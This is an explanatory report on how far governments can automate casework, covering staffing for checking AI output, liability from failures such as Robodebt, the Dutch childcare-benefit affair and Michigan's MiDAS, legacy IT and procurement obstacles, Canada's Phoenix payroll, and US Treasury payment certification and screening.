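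Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favours keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for what happens. The two men were partly answering different questions, since Phogat was talking about who is to blame and Rojas about who is available to do the checking. An agency can be responsible for a system without having enough staff to check it.

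Checking AI also takes more time than agencies may expect. When Ledingham and colleagues had an AI model redesign 10,000 British civil service roles, the share of working time spent on assurance, which includes reviewing AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. These were a model's proposals, and no department has carried them out. They suggest that an agency that automates preparation needs more people to check the work, at least at first. An agency that has already cut staff may not have them.

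The people who leave may also be the ones who could tell when the software is wrong. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* that mass layoffs make it harder for an agency to oversee its AI. He warns that if a court found one AI-based enforcement action unlawful, the ruling could cast doubt on years of other actions that relied on the same system.

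Losing tenure can't explain the shortage of checkers at the Agriculture Department. According to Bednar, the June order listed only 81 of the department's positions, in a workforce of more than 74,000. Almost everyone who still works there is as hard to dismiss as before, but Rojas doesn't think there are enough of them to check the software.

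## How far do liability and public trust hold automation back?

An agency is responsible for what its software does, even if it has too few people to check it. This should make governments cautious, since a faulty program can harm hundreds of thousands of people before anyone corrects it. But Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan all used software to pursue benefit claimants despite the legal risks, and most of the cost came years later.

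### Who pays when the software is wrong?

When government employees wrong someone in the course of their work, the state usually pays. Under a rule called vicarious liability, employers have to compensate people for such wrongs, and this often applies to governments too, although immunities and short deadlines can limit claims against them.

The official who approved the software rarely pays anything. US certifying officers are an exception because they can be personally liable for the money. Government lawyers can face professional discipline. A supplier may have to compensate the agency if its product breaches the contract, but it has a good defence if the program did what the agency asked for. Sometimes nobody pays, because the person harmed never learns that the decision was wrong or misses the deadline for suing.

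### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was the popular name for a debt-collection programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. To find people who had under-reported their earnings, the department used tax office figures for what each person had earned over a longer period. According to the federal judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the department spread this income evenly across the period, then compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported.

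Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. The student's income for the year was A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The program would count A$500 as unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) notes that many recipients' earnings varied significantly from one fortnight to the next, so the method often gave the wrong answer.

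Averaging might have been a reasonable way to choose which records to check, but the department asked people to explain discrepancies and declared a debt if they couldn't. This reversed the burden of proof, since the government would normally have to show that someone owed it money. People often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, even though the department had the power to obtain them itself. The programme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

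If a person did not reply, a possible debt flagged by the software became a decision that they owed the money. The department took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the programme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said it needed no new legislation. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved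 it on 25 March, as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly objecting to the inaccurate debts, and some suggested that averaging was unlawful. The department paused the programme in January 2017 to fix what it treated as operational problems. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the programme complied with the law, and it resumed. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was legal.

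Some people appealed to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department stopped using averaging only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method broke the law.

Many safeguards that people now propose for AI already existed in this case, including departmental lawyers, an outside investigator and a right of appeal. They failed partly because officials hid information from the people who needed it, and partly because the department could lose an appeal from one person without changing the program for everyone else.

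### Who answered for it, and what it cost

After a change of government, Australia set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, and a body with the power to audit the systems (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The commission also recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any related legal advice. Australia has since implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according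 to the anti-corruption commission.

The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The anti-corruption commission then investigated Morrison and five officials. It found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because key admissions they made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

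The state paid instead, first through a settlement of about A$112 million that a court approved in 2021 for people whose money the government had taken, on top of refunds. The royal commission then released many thousands of documents, which claimants used to allege that officials had known the programme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for claimants. He thought it would have been easy to hold the government responsible for its officials' conduct, but harder to prove what each official had known.

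Most individual payments will be small. A claimant can take a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on the type of debt, or try to prove a larger loss. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the programme began.

TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. This figure seems to include roughly A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled without collecting. The government would then pay out roughly A$1.4 billion, and more than half of that would be refunds of money it had taken from people.

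### The Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch childcare-benefit affair cost far more, though it had about a tenth as many recognised victims. From the early 2010s, the tax authorities used an algorithm to help identify parents who might be committing fraud, and some of its risk indicators were discriminatory. Under the law, even an innocent mistake could mean repaying all the benefit a family had received, so officials applying it without software could also have ruined people. Thousands of families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

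The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a Dutch finance minister's written answers to parliament, puts the cost of the repair operation at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. By then the government had recognised 43,753 victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. It has made up to €11.6 billion available and hopes to finish compensating them by the end of 2027.

Michigan paid much less. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, to decide fraud cases automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged a 93% error rate when no human reviewed the system's findings. The state also confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings from the first two years were false. When announcing a settlement, the Michigan Attorney General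 (2022) said the agency had seized people's wages and tax refunds without due process.

Claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought them for seven years before its Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). About 3,000 people share the resulting $20 million settlement, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. But the agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken after a cut-off date, though a separate settlement let many others have fraud findings reversed and claim refunds.

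The $20 million settlement was less than half of what MiDAS had cost. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state planned to spend another $78 million on replacing it. Because compensation was the smallest of these expenses, a finance official might conclude from MiDAS that the state should buy better software.

### Why the cost arrives late

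An agency can count the savings from automation in its next budget. The legal costs come after people have discovered the error, found a lawyer and won or settled, and by then somebody else may be in office. Michigan's scandal began under Governor Rick Snyder, and the state settled under his successor, Gretchen Whitmer. In Australia, the government that approved Robodebt in 2015 agreed to the first settlement, but its opponents were in power by the second.

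Many people never claim. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second Australian settlement, equivalent to fewer than a third of those who had received unlawful debts. One person's win doesn't necessarily help others, so the royal commission wanted the tribunal to publish its important social security decisions and the department to bring them to senior officials' attention.

How much the government paid also depended on luck. Without the royal commission, the claimants would probably have lacked the documents they needed to reopen the Australian case, and compensation would have stayed at A$112 million. Liability may hold automation back more in future, because a government lawyer can now point to Robodebt when a minister proposes something similar. But lawyers correctly advised in 2014 that the programme needed a change in the law, and it went ahead without one.

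European law tries to limit fully automated decisions in advance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can still automate such decisions by passing a law that authorises this and includes suitable safeguards. An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German company SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The EU AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits. But National Law Review's *EU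 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A simple averaging formula like Robodebt's might not count as AI under the Act, although Article 22 could still apply to it.

### Can public distrust stop a system sooner?

Public anger could in principle stop a programme faster than a court, since a minister can suspend it within days of critical press coverage. Criticism of Robodebt was widespread within about eighteen months, and the department paused it. But the royal commission found that Alan Tudge, who became the responsible minister in 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The government could also answer its critics by citing the Ombudsman's favourable report. The programme then ran for two and a half more years.

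Public opinion can also push governments towards automation. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and people who have never claimed benefits may like the idea of software that catches cheats. Michigan's agency later drew criticism for the opposite mistake, paying billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic. An audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Such criticism gives an agency a strong reason to buy more fraud-detection software, even after MiDAS.

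In The Regulatory Review, Karanicolas argues that AI could erode trust in agencies and belief in their legitimacy, and that the damage could be catastrophic if agencies ignore problems until leaks or public outrage force them to act. This is plausible, but he gives no survey evidence. The three scandals aren't enough evidence either, because they show how people reacted to systems that had failed, and the public might feel differently about one that worked.

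These cases do suggest that the type of decision matters. Dutch computers were already deciding most child-benefit claims and tax returns in the 2010s, but the pursuit of supposed fraud brought down a government. People probably mind automation less when it provides a routine service than when it accuses them of something. If so, they should object even more to automated decisions about guilt or prison, though none of these cases tests that directly. The difference may also have little to do with machines, since people resent false accusations from human officials too.

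### Is a human office any better?

Agencies often add a human reviewer to reassure the public. Michigan's 93% error rate applied to findings that nobody had reviewed, which suggests that reviewers caught many mistakes. But a reviewer who simply accepts the computer's answer, as the Dutch grants officers did, may reassure the public without making decisions more accurate.

People might also reasonably prefer a consistent machine to a slow or biased office. According to the Tweede Kamer, judges have given the Dutch office that compensates parents a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and the office missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Its quick first check also failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted as victims. Many of these parents would presumably have been happy for a program to pay them on the day they applied. Officials can also be prejudiced, as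 the Dutch grants officers sometimes were against girls.

Consistency only helps if the rule is right. Robodebt applied the same faulty averaging to everyone, and software can apply a prejudice consistently too, as it did with the Dutch risk indicators. A bad program can harm everyone whose record it processes, while a bad caseworker's harm is limited to one caseload. But a consistent error is easier to undo. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel all the debts that relied on it. It would be very hard to work out which students had lost money because of a particular officer's opinions about girls.

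Governments could get much of the speed of automation with less of the danger by letting software approve applications but leaving refusals and fraud accusations to people. Automated solar permits already work roughly like this. A mistaken approval usually costs the government some money, while a mistaken debt falls on someone who may have thrown away the payslips that would disprove it. But governments have an incentive to do the opposite, because wrongful debts look like savings until somebody sues, whereas auditors and journalists notice improper payments fairly quickly.

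## How much do old computer systems and procurement rules slow automation?

People in Britain can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. Caseworkers then retype the details into several separate old systems, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). An AI model could probably read an application and calculate the benefit in seconds. But if it can't enter the result in those systems, a caseworker still has to type it in.

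Old computer systems delay automation most in casework that ends with a change to somebody's record. They matter much less for work that starts and ends with a document. Procurement rules can delay any use of AI, although the US has loosened them since 2025.

### Why a capable model isn't enough

A legacy system is an old computer system that an organisation still uses even though it is costly to maintain and hard to connect to new software. Many legacy systems store up the day's changes and process them as a batch overnight. An AI agent could take a pensioner's new address over the phone, but it might have to wait until the next morning to check whether the system had accepted it.

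Some of the rules may exist only in the code. Suppose a 1988 law gave certain widows a higher pension, and a programmer who has since retired added the exception to the code but not to the manual. The old program pays those widows correctly, but a model that learned the rules from the manual would underpay them.

One person's records are often split between databases that can't easily exchange information. Britain's tax department, HMRC, needs extra software to share data from its systems written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Only 27% of respondents to the British review's survey thought their data gave them a comprehensive view of their organisation's operations. Some public bodies also treat data as their own property and resist sharing it.

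Security classifications add another barrier. A department that has approved a model for ordinary office documents usually has to install a separate copy on a restricted network, and approve that copy too, before it can use the model on secret documents.

### How much of government runs on old systems?

The 24 largest US agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing technology in fiscal 2025, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, a July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office. That total includes modern systems, and nobody knows how much goes to old ones because the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to separate the two.

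GAO asked each agency for the three systems it most needed to modernise, then picked the 11 worst. They were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. Two of the 11 belonged to the Treasury. They were 59 and 51 years old, and few people still know the languages they use. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising only three of those.

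In Britain, the 2025 review estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy. Maintaining an old system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, which leaves less money to replace it. Half of those surveyed said money for fixing old systems frequently went to something else. The agency that licenses drivers delayed its modernisation to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. The Treasury and the Government Digital Service now monitor departments' spending to prevent such diversions, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

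It is hard to tell whether Britain has made progress since then. Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government's AI plans, says watchdog* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no money for repairs. The science and technology department then suspended its reporting on legacy systems because departments found it a burden. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in April 2026 that a full account of what departments had fixed was therefore unavailable.

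Age is also a poor guide to how much work a system wastes. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, told the committee that the department's severity scores don't reliably show where staff rely on manual workarounds or duplicate each other's work (reply summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). This makes sense because most legacy systems are the result of earlier automation. A program from the 1970s may calculate millions of tax bills without staff involvement, and the difficulty comes when an agency wants AI to handle the cases that the program can't.

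### Phoenix, a payroll system that didn't work

Replacing an old system can leave a government worse off. In 2016 Canada introduced Phoenix, a payroll system for its public servants, and moved most of the work to a central Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

Phoenix automated pay calculation, but people still had to give it the right information. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026) describes the process. When an employee changes jobs, the employee or their manager sends the Pay Centre a form by post, email or fax. The employee's department enters data in its own personnel system, which passes it to Phoenix. A compensation advisor at the centre then processes the request and types in more data. Phoenix calculates the pay, and the department reviews and authorises it.

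As the work moved to Miramichi, departments cut many of their compensation advisors, the specialists who know the pay rules and their exceptions. They did this before Phoenix had shown that it could pay people correctly. After the launch, some employees received too little, some too much and some nothing at all, and the government had lost many of the people best able to correct the mistakes.

Public Services and Procurement Canada runs the Pay Centre. Its briefing *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the number of transactions waiting there fell by 412,000, or 65%, between January 2018 and March 2026. This implies a drop from a peak of roughly 630,000 to roughly 220,000. The Auditor General, who may have counted slightly differently, found a backlog of 233,653 transactions in September 2025. It affected more than 133,000 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions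 were over a year old.

Phoenix initially cost C$309 million, according to iNFOnews' *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. In June 2025 a senior official said that fixing its problems had cost more than C$5 billion, GPA's *[Canada] Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* reports. That is at least sixteen times the initial cost.

Canada is now replacing its Phoenix payroll system with a commercial product called Dayforce. The supplier's ten-year contract is worth almost C$351 million, but the government's preliminary estimate for the whole project is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs of moving departments to the new system. Global News reports that the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, called the estimate "rough" and expects the real cost to be higher. The planning phase should last until June 2027. According to Lethbridge Herald's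 *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026), all departments are due to have moved by March 2031, about three years earlier than the government first planned. Until then, the government has to run both systems, and any errors it hasn't cleared from Phoenix could carry over to Dayforce.

Hogan's office thinks the new project is well managed so far. But the government and the unions haven't agreed on simpler pay rules, even though the need for them was one of the main lessons of Phoenix. So the department is building add-ons that let Dayforce apply the old rules, at a cost of at least C$4 million a year. Simplifying the rules depends on what employees would accept in exchange for giving up an allowance or a special overtime rate, which better software can't settle.

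The US Department of Veterans Affairs has had similar trouble with its health records. It abandoned three attempts to modernise them after 2001 and began a fourth in 2017. In April 2023, when five medical centres were using the new system, the department paused the rollout because veterans and clinicians said the system wasn't meeting expectations. According to GAO, users at those five centres were still generally dissatisfied in 2025, although the department had decided to resume the rollout.

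Some large projects do succeed. Britain's EU Settlement Scheme, which gave European residents the right to stay after Brexit, automated residence checks for over six million people with help from the tax and benefits departments. It was a new service, so the Home Office didn't have to reproduce decades of exceptions or clear an old backlog first.

### Why buying AI takes so long

Much of the federal process for buying technology is suited to software that changes slowly. A cloud service normally needs approval through FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, which has traditionally required a large package of evidence at the start. An agency must also assess the system's security at one point in time before granting its own permission to run it, called an authorisation to operate. Brookings notes that a major change typically triggers another assessment. AI companies may release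 several new models a year, so an agency may approve one that the supplier is about to replace.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US agencies need advance approval for some surveys and forms, so asking the public whether a tool works can be delayed by the six to nine months that approval takes. The long US budget cycle adds more delay. In Britain, departments find it easier to get money for capital projects than for running costs. That suited them when they bought their own computers, but suppliers now mostly sell AI as a subscription or charge for each use, which makes it a running cost.

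These checks matter because a careless connection to a tax or health database could expose millions of records. An agency can replace a chatbot that writes bad summaries much more easily than it can recover leaked medical files. It is therefore reasonable to spend longer approving an agent that can change records than one that only reads public documents.

Agencies can also become locked in to a supplier. Some British councils can't easily connect new software to their old systems because the existing suppliers make this difficult or charge a lot for it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) names lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government, and criticises ministers for seeming comfortable with it. But lock-in can sometimes speed up adoption. If a department already uses Microsoft for its documents and email, Microsoft can add an AI assistant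 without the department holding a new procurement competition.

The US has made several of these steps easier since 2025. Under a scheme called OneGov, the government negotiates software prices centrally so that each agency doesn't have to. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A shared platform called USAi lets agencies try different models. FedRAMP 20x is meant to shorten security approval, partly by dropping the requirement that an agency sponsor each product. In memoranda from April 2025, the White House also told agencies to buy AI faster and to avoid depending on one supplier.

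That last instruction is sensible, because a $1 price is unlikely to last and an agency can also lose a supplier for political reasons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, after a public dispute over issues including surveillance and the use of AI in war. An agency that had built its casework around Anthropic's model would then have had reason to worry about replacing it.

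Britain has moved more slowly. In spring 2026 the science and technology department paused its strategy on when to buy technology and when to build it, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The department also delayed its AI procurement framework until September, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

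### Models without access to the work

Cheap contracts have mostly given officials a chatbot in a browser. Amy Gleason runs the US DOGE Service and is also a senior official at the agency that administers Medicare. At an event on 5 November 2026, she said staff at that agency and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, can use models to compare and analyse documents but don't have agents, according to MeriTalk. She thinks the real change will come from connecting models "to where the work happens".

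Her description is probably right about most staff, though it can't fit the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department and already uses agents in product reviews. An official who has to copy a case into a chatbot and then copy the answer back saves some reading and writing time, but the rest of the process stays the same.

Gleason contrasted this with the agent she uses at home. After months of trying to recover taxes that the District of Columbia had wrongly withheld, she gave the problem to her agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill to prove her address, requested the bill, uploaded it and phoned the city to follow up. She hadn't yet confirmed that the refund would arrive. Members of the public may soon have better automation than the officials who handle their cases, and those officials could then face many more applications and follow-up calls.

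### Can AI get around the old systems?

Gleason's agent used the same website and phone line as everyone else, so the city didn't have to modernise anything. An agent inside government could similarly read an old system's screen and type into it, as a clerk does. If this works reliably, old systems would delay automation much less than the audits suggest. A department could then stop retyping Pension Credit applications by hand years before it replaced its old systems.

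There is little public evidence yet that agencies can do this at scale, and it wouldn't remove every obstacle. The agent would still have to wait for the overnight batch, and it might not discover an undocumented rule until the system rejected an entry. It would also need permission to act. Gleason pointed out that an agent with a person's login can have all of that person's access, even if it needs to do only a few tasks. An old system may have no way to let an agent change an address but not a bank account.

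AI can also help engineers rewrite old code. Mian told Parliament that AI tools had completed nine months of work in four weeks in a pilot at Britain's environment department, which then carried on without outside help. The science and technology department has since extended the pilots to four more organisations. The time saving is the government's own figure for one pilot, and the work may have been unusually suitable.

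Rewriting code is only part of replacing a system. Someone has to decide whether a strange rule in the old program reflects the law or a mistake, clean up the data, test the new version on real cases and train the staff. AI could help with most of this, but Canada would still have to negotiate its pay rules. Faster coding will probably shorten modernisation projects, but by much less than a factor of ten.

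The British government seems to believe that old systems are the more pressing problem. In spring 2026 it closed several of its own AI pilots, including Redbox, which summarised policy documents and helped prepare briefings, to speed up the replacement of old systems. The minister added that widely available commercial tools had overtaken some of the pilots. But according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026), the government decided in July to dismantle the department in charge of this work, which may delay it further.

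### Which functions have to wait

Old systems slow automation most in tax, benefits, pensions, payroll and health records. Detailed rules and high volumes also make these functions some of the easiest to automate in principle. Payment certification is in the same group because the final check takes place inside the payment process. A study that scores only whether a model could do the tasks will therefore predict change too early in many of these offices.

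Old computer systems slow legal drafting, policy briefings and summaries of public consultations much less. A government lawyer's files are mostly statutes, judgments, emails and memos, which a model can read without connecting to a database from the 1970s. The finished work is also a document, which the lawyer can simply email. Confidential or classified files still need an approved model on a secure network, but an agency can arrange that without replacing its case system. AI may therefore start drafting legal opinions in some departments before it can update a pensioner's address in others, even though the opinion requires far more judgement.

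## Can software replace the official who certifies a payment?

The US Treasury can't normally pay an agency's bill until one of the agency's certifying officers approves it. Computers were doing much of the routine checking long before modern AI, and in 2026 Treasury screened most of the payments it makes for other agencies. But software that confirms a payee is alive can't determine whether Congress allowed the spending, and it doesn't help someone whose money the government has decided to withhold.

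### From the agency to the bank

Suppose a company repairs the roof of a federal office building and bills the agency $40,000. An employee confirms that the company did the work, and a manager approves the bill. A data entry operator then uses a Treasury system to add the bill to a payment schedule, which is a batch of payments of the same type. A different person, the certifying officer, examines the schedule and certifies it. A second Treasury system validates the schedule and sends the money to the company's bank. Before paying, Treasury compares the company's name and taxpayer number with a database of overdue debts, and it may keep part of the $40,000 if the company owes the government money.

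The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) audits sensitive payment systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of Treasury that made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth more than $6 trillion in fiscal 2025. The auditors drew one of their samples from 56,030 payment schedules covering about two months. More than a billion payments a year go through the same system, so an average schedule must contain roughly 3,000 payments. A schedule might contain only one payment, such as for a roof repair, but nobody reads every line of a monthly pension run.

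The law gives the certifying and disbursing officials very different things to check. Under section 3325 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the disbursing official, who sends the money, may pay only on a certified voucher (the document that requests payment). If necessary, this official examines the voucher to see that it is in proper form, certified and approved, and correctly calculated.

Section 3528 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records and for the calculation. The officer is also responsible for whether the payment is legal under the appropriation, the money Congress has set aside for a particular purpose.

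For example, Congress might fund lighthouse repairs, and an agency might try to spend the money on a visitor centre next to a lighthouse. If the builder exists, the bill is accurate and the bank account is real, Treasury's disbursing official would have no reason to object. The certifying officer should still refuse unless the appropriation also covers visitor centres.

### Personal liability

The threat of having to repay improper payments themselves is supposed to make certifying officers careful. According to *Relief from Liability*, a training aid from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, an officer automatically owes the money as soon as an improper payment goes out, and can ask for relief only afterwards.

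The law provides two grounds for relief. The first applies if the officer relied on official records and couldn't have discovered the truth through reasonable diligence. This might cover an officer who certified a pension because the official file contained a false date of birth. The second applies if the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for its money.

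The statute still names the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and works for Congress, as the person who grants relief. But in 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this violated the separation of powers, and officers now apply through their own agencies. The office also said that an advance decision from the Comptroller General wouldn't protect an officer who then certified a wrong payment, but that the Justice Department wouldn't sue to recover the money if the officer had followed an opinion from the agency's general counsel.

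This makes the certifying officer less independent than the statute suggests. An officer who doubts that a payment is legal has to ask the general counsel of the agency that wants to make it, and is protected from a lawsuit after following the answer. President Trump's June 2026 order also made it easier to dismiss some of these general counsels. The officer can still refuse a payment that the general counsel has approved, but doing so takes more courage and brings no extra legal protection.

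### Relying on the system

Certifying officers stopped looking at every bill decades ago. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes the older method, in which an officer's staff compared the order for each purchase with the invoice and the report confirming that the goods had arrived. They checked quantities, prices and quality, and looked for the required approvals.

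In the 1960s agencies began checking only a random sample of small invoices. They could do this if checking the sample, plus the expected losses from errors it missed, would cost less than checking every invoice. In the 1980s they made wider use of "fast pay", which lets an agency pay some suppliers first and confirm the delivery later.

By 2000, GAO thought it was "virtually impossible" for certifying officers to review all invoices before authorising payment, and said they had to rely on systems, internal controls and other staff. But it also said that new technology left their basic responsibilities "unaltered", so it wanted officers to have documented assurance that the systems worked and kept working.

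That is a reasonable rule for a program that adds up invoices, because someone can test the program and record the results. The rule is harder to apply to a language model that reads a contractor's letter and concludes that the work is finished. The model could do much of the old three-document comparison, even on messy paperwork that simpler programs can't handle. But a certifying officer would need to know how often it is wrong on that kind of contract, and would have to find out again each time the supplier replaced the model.

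Human certification isn't very reliable either. In the 2026 audit, the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that an official at an agency that disburses its own money had submitted six international payment schedules twice, under the same schedule numbers. Treasury's system issued the duplicate payments, worth nearly $300,000, and the agency took 38 days to recover the money. A program could have caught the duplicates by comparing schedule numbers. The Fiscal Service blamed the agency for failing to verify the payments before certifying them, and the auditors replied that Treasury should also have had a control.

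The auditors also found more than 560,000 payments over two months, worth about $23 billion, with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as numbers containing letters or made up entirely of nines. The Internal Revenue Service originated 98% of these payments. Many may have gone to the right people, but without a valid number Treasury couldn't check whether the payees owed the government money. The law has required agencies to include taxpayer numbers with certified vouchers since 1996, but for years officials certified vouchers without them and Treasury's software accepted those vouchers.

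Even the forms that give people authority over payments were often incomplete. Of 66 forms appointing certifying officers and others involved in the process, 31 had missing fields. Some lacked the person's signature or the date they completed the required training. An official's signature on a payment is a weak safeguard if nobody has confirmed that the official understands what it means. The auditors didn't choose these forms at random, so the share of incomplete forms may be different across the government.

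### Executive Order 14249

Executive Order 14249, which Trump signed on 25 March 2025, gives Treasury a larger role in checking payments. The order, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (Federal Register, 2025), lists nine criteria a voucher must meet before a certifying officer approves it.

Five of them are about the payee or the format. The amount and the payee's name should be correct, the voucher should include a proper taxpayer or Social Security number, and the payee should be alive. The bank account should be open and belong to the payee or the payee's designee, and summary schedules should follow Treasury's standard format. Two more require the reference number of the contract or grant, where there is one. The last two are about the government's money. Funds must have been available when the agency took on the obligation, and the appropriation must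 be available for the purpose stated in the voucher.

This final criterion is the legal question that certifying officers already had to answer. Software can check only a small part of it. In January 2026 Renata Miskell, a Treasury official, told a congressional subcommittee that Treasury had begun checking that vouchers contain valid accounting codes and that the accounts have enough money (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). The voucher for the lighthouse visitor centre would pass both tests, because it would have the code for the lighthouse fund, which is a real fund with money in it.

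The order is also more tentative than its title suggests. It directs the Treasury secretary to "consider" issuing the criteria, and to consider whether Treasury should return payments that don't meet them and notify the certifying officer. Agencies can ask for exemptions. But once Treasury issues instructions, certifying officers must comply with them.

### What the screening found

Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), a news report based on the department's announcement. It chose to return about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, because the payees appeared to have died. That is about one in 81,000 payments and about 0.005% of the money.

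These shares are tiny, but the screening may still be well worth doing because a computer can compare a name with a list at almost no cost. However, it doesn't address most fraud. The executive order cites a GAO estimate that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, and $175 million is less than a thousandth of the lower figure. Most fraud presumably involves living people with real bank accounts who misreport their income or bill for work they haven't done.

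The rate also rose sharply during the year. The Treasury Department's earlier announcement, *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, gave totals of 885 million payments screened and 4,900 returned. So Treasury returned about 8,600 of the next 215 million or so, roughly seven times the earlier rate. Treasury might have started screening programmes with worse records, or become better at finding dead payees. Looser matching would also produce more returns, but some would be payments to living people.

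Neither announcement gives the number of payees who turned out to be alive. That number matters because a pensioner wrongly listed as dead could miss the rent. Treasury sends these payments back to the agency for review, which at least gives someone a chance to catch the mistake before that happens.

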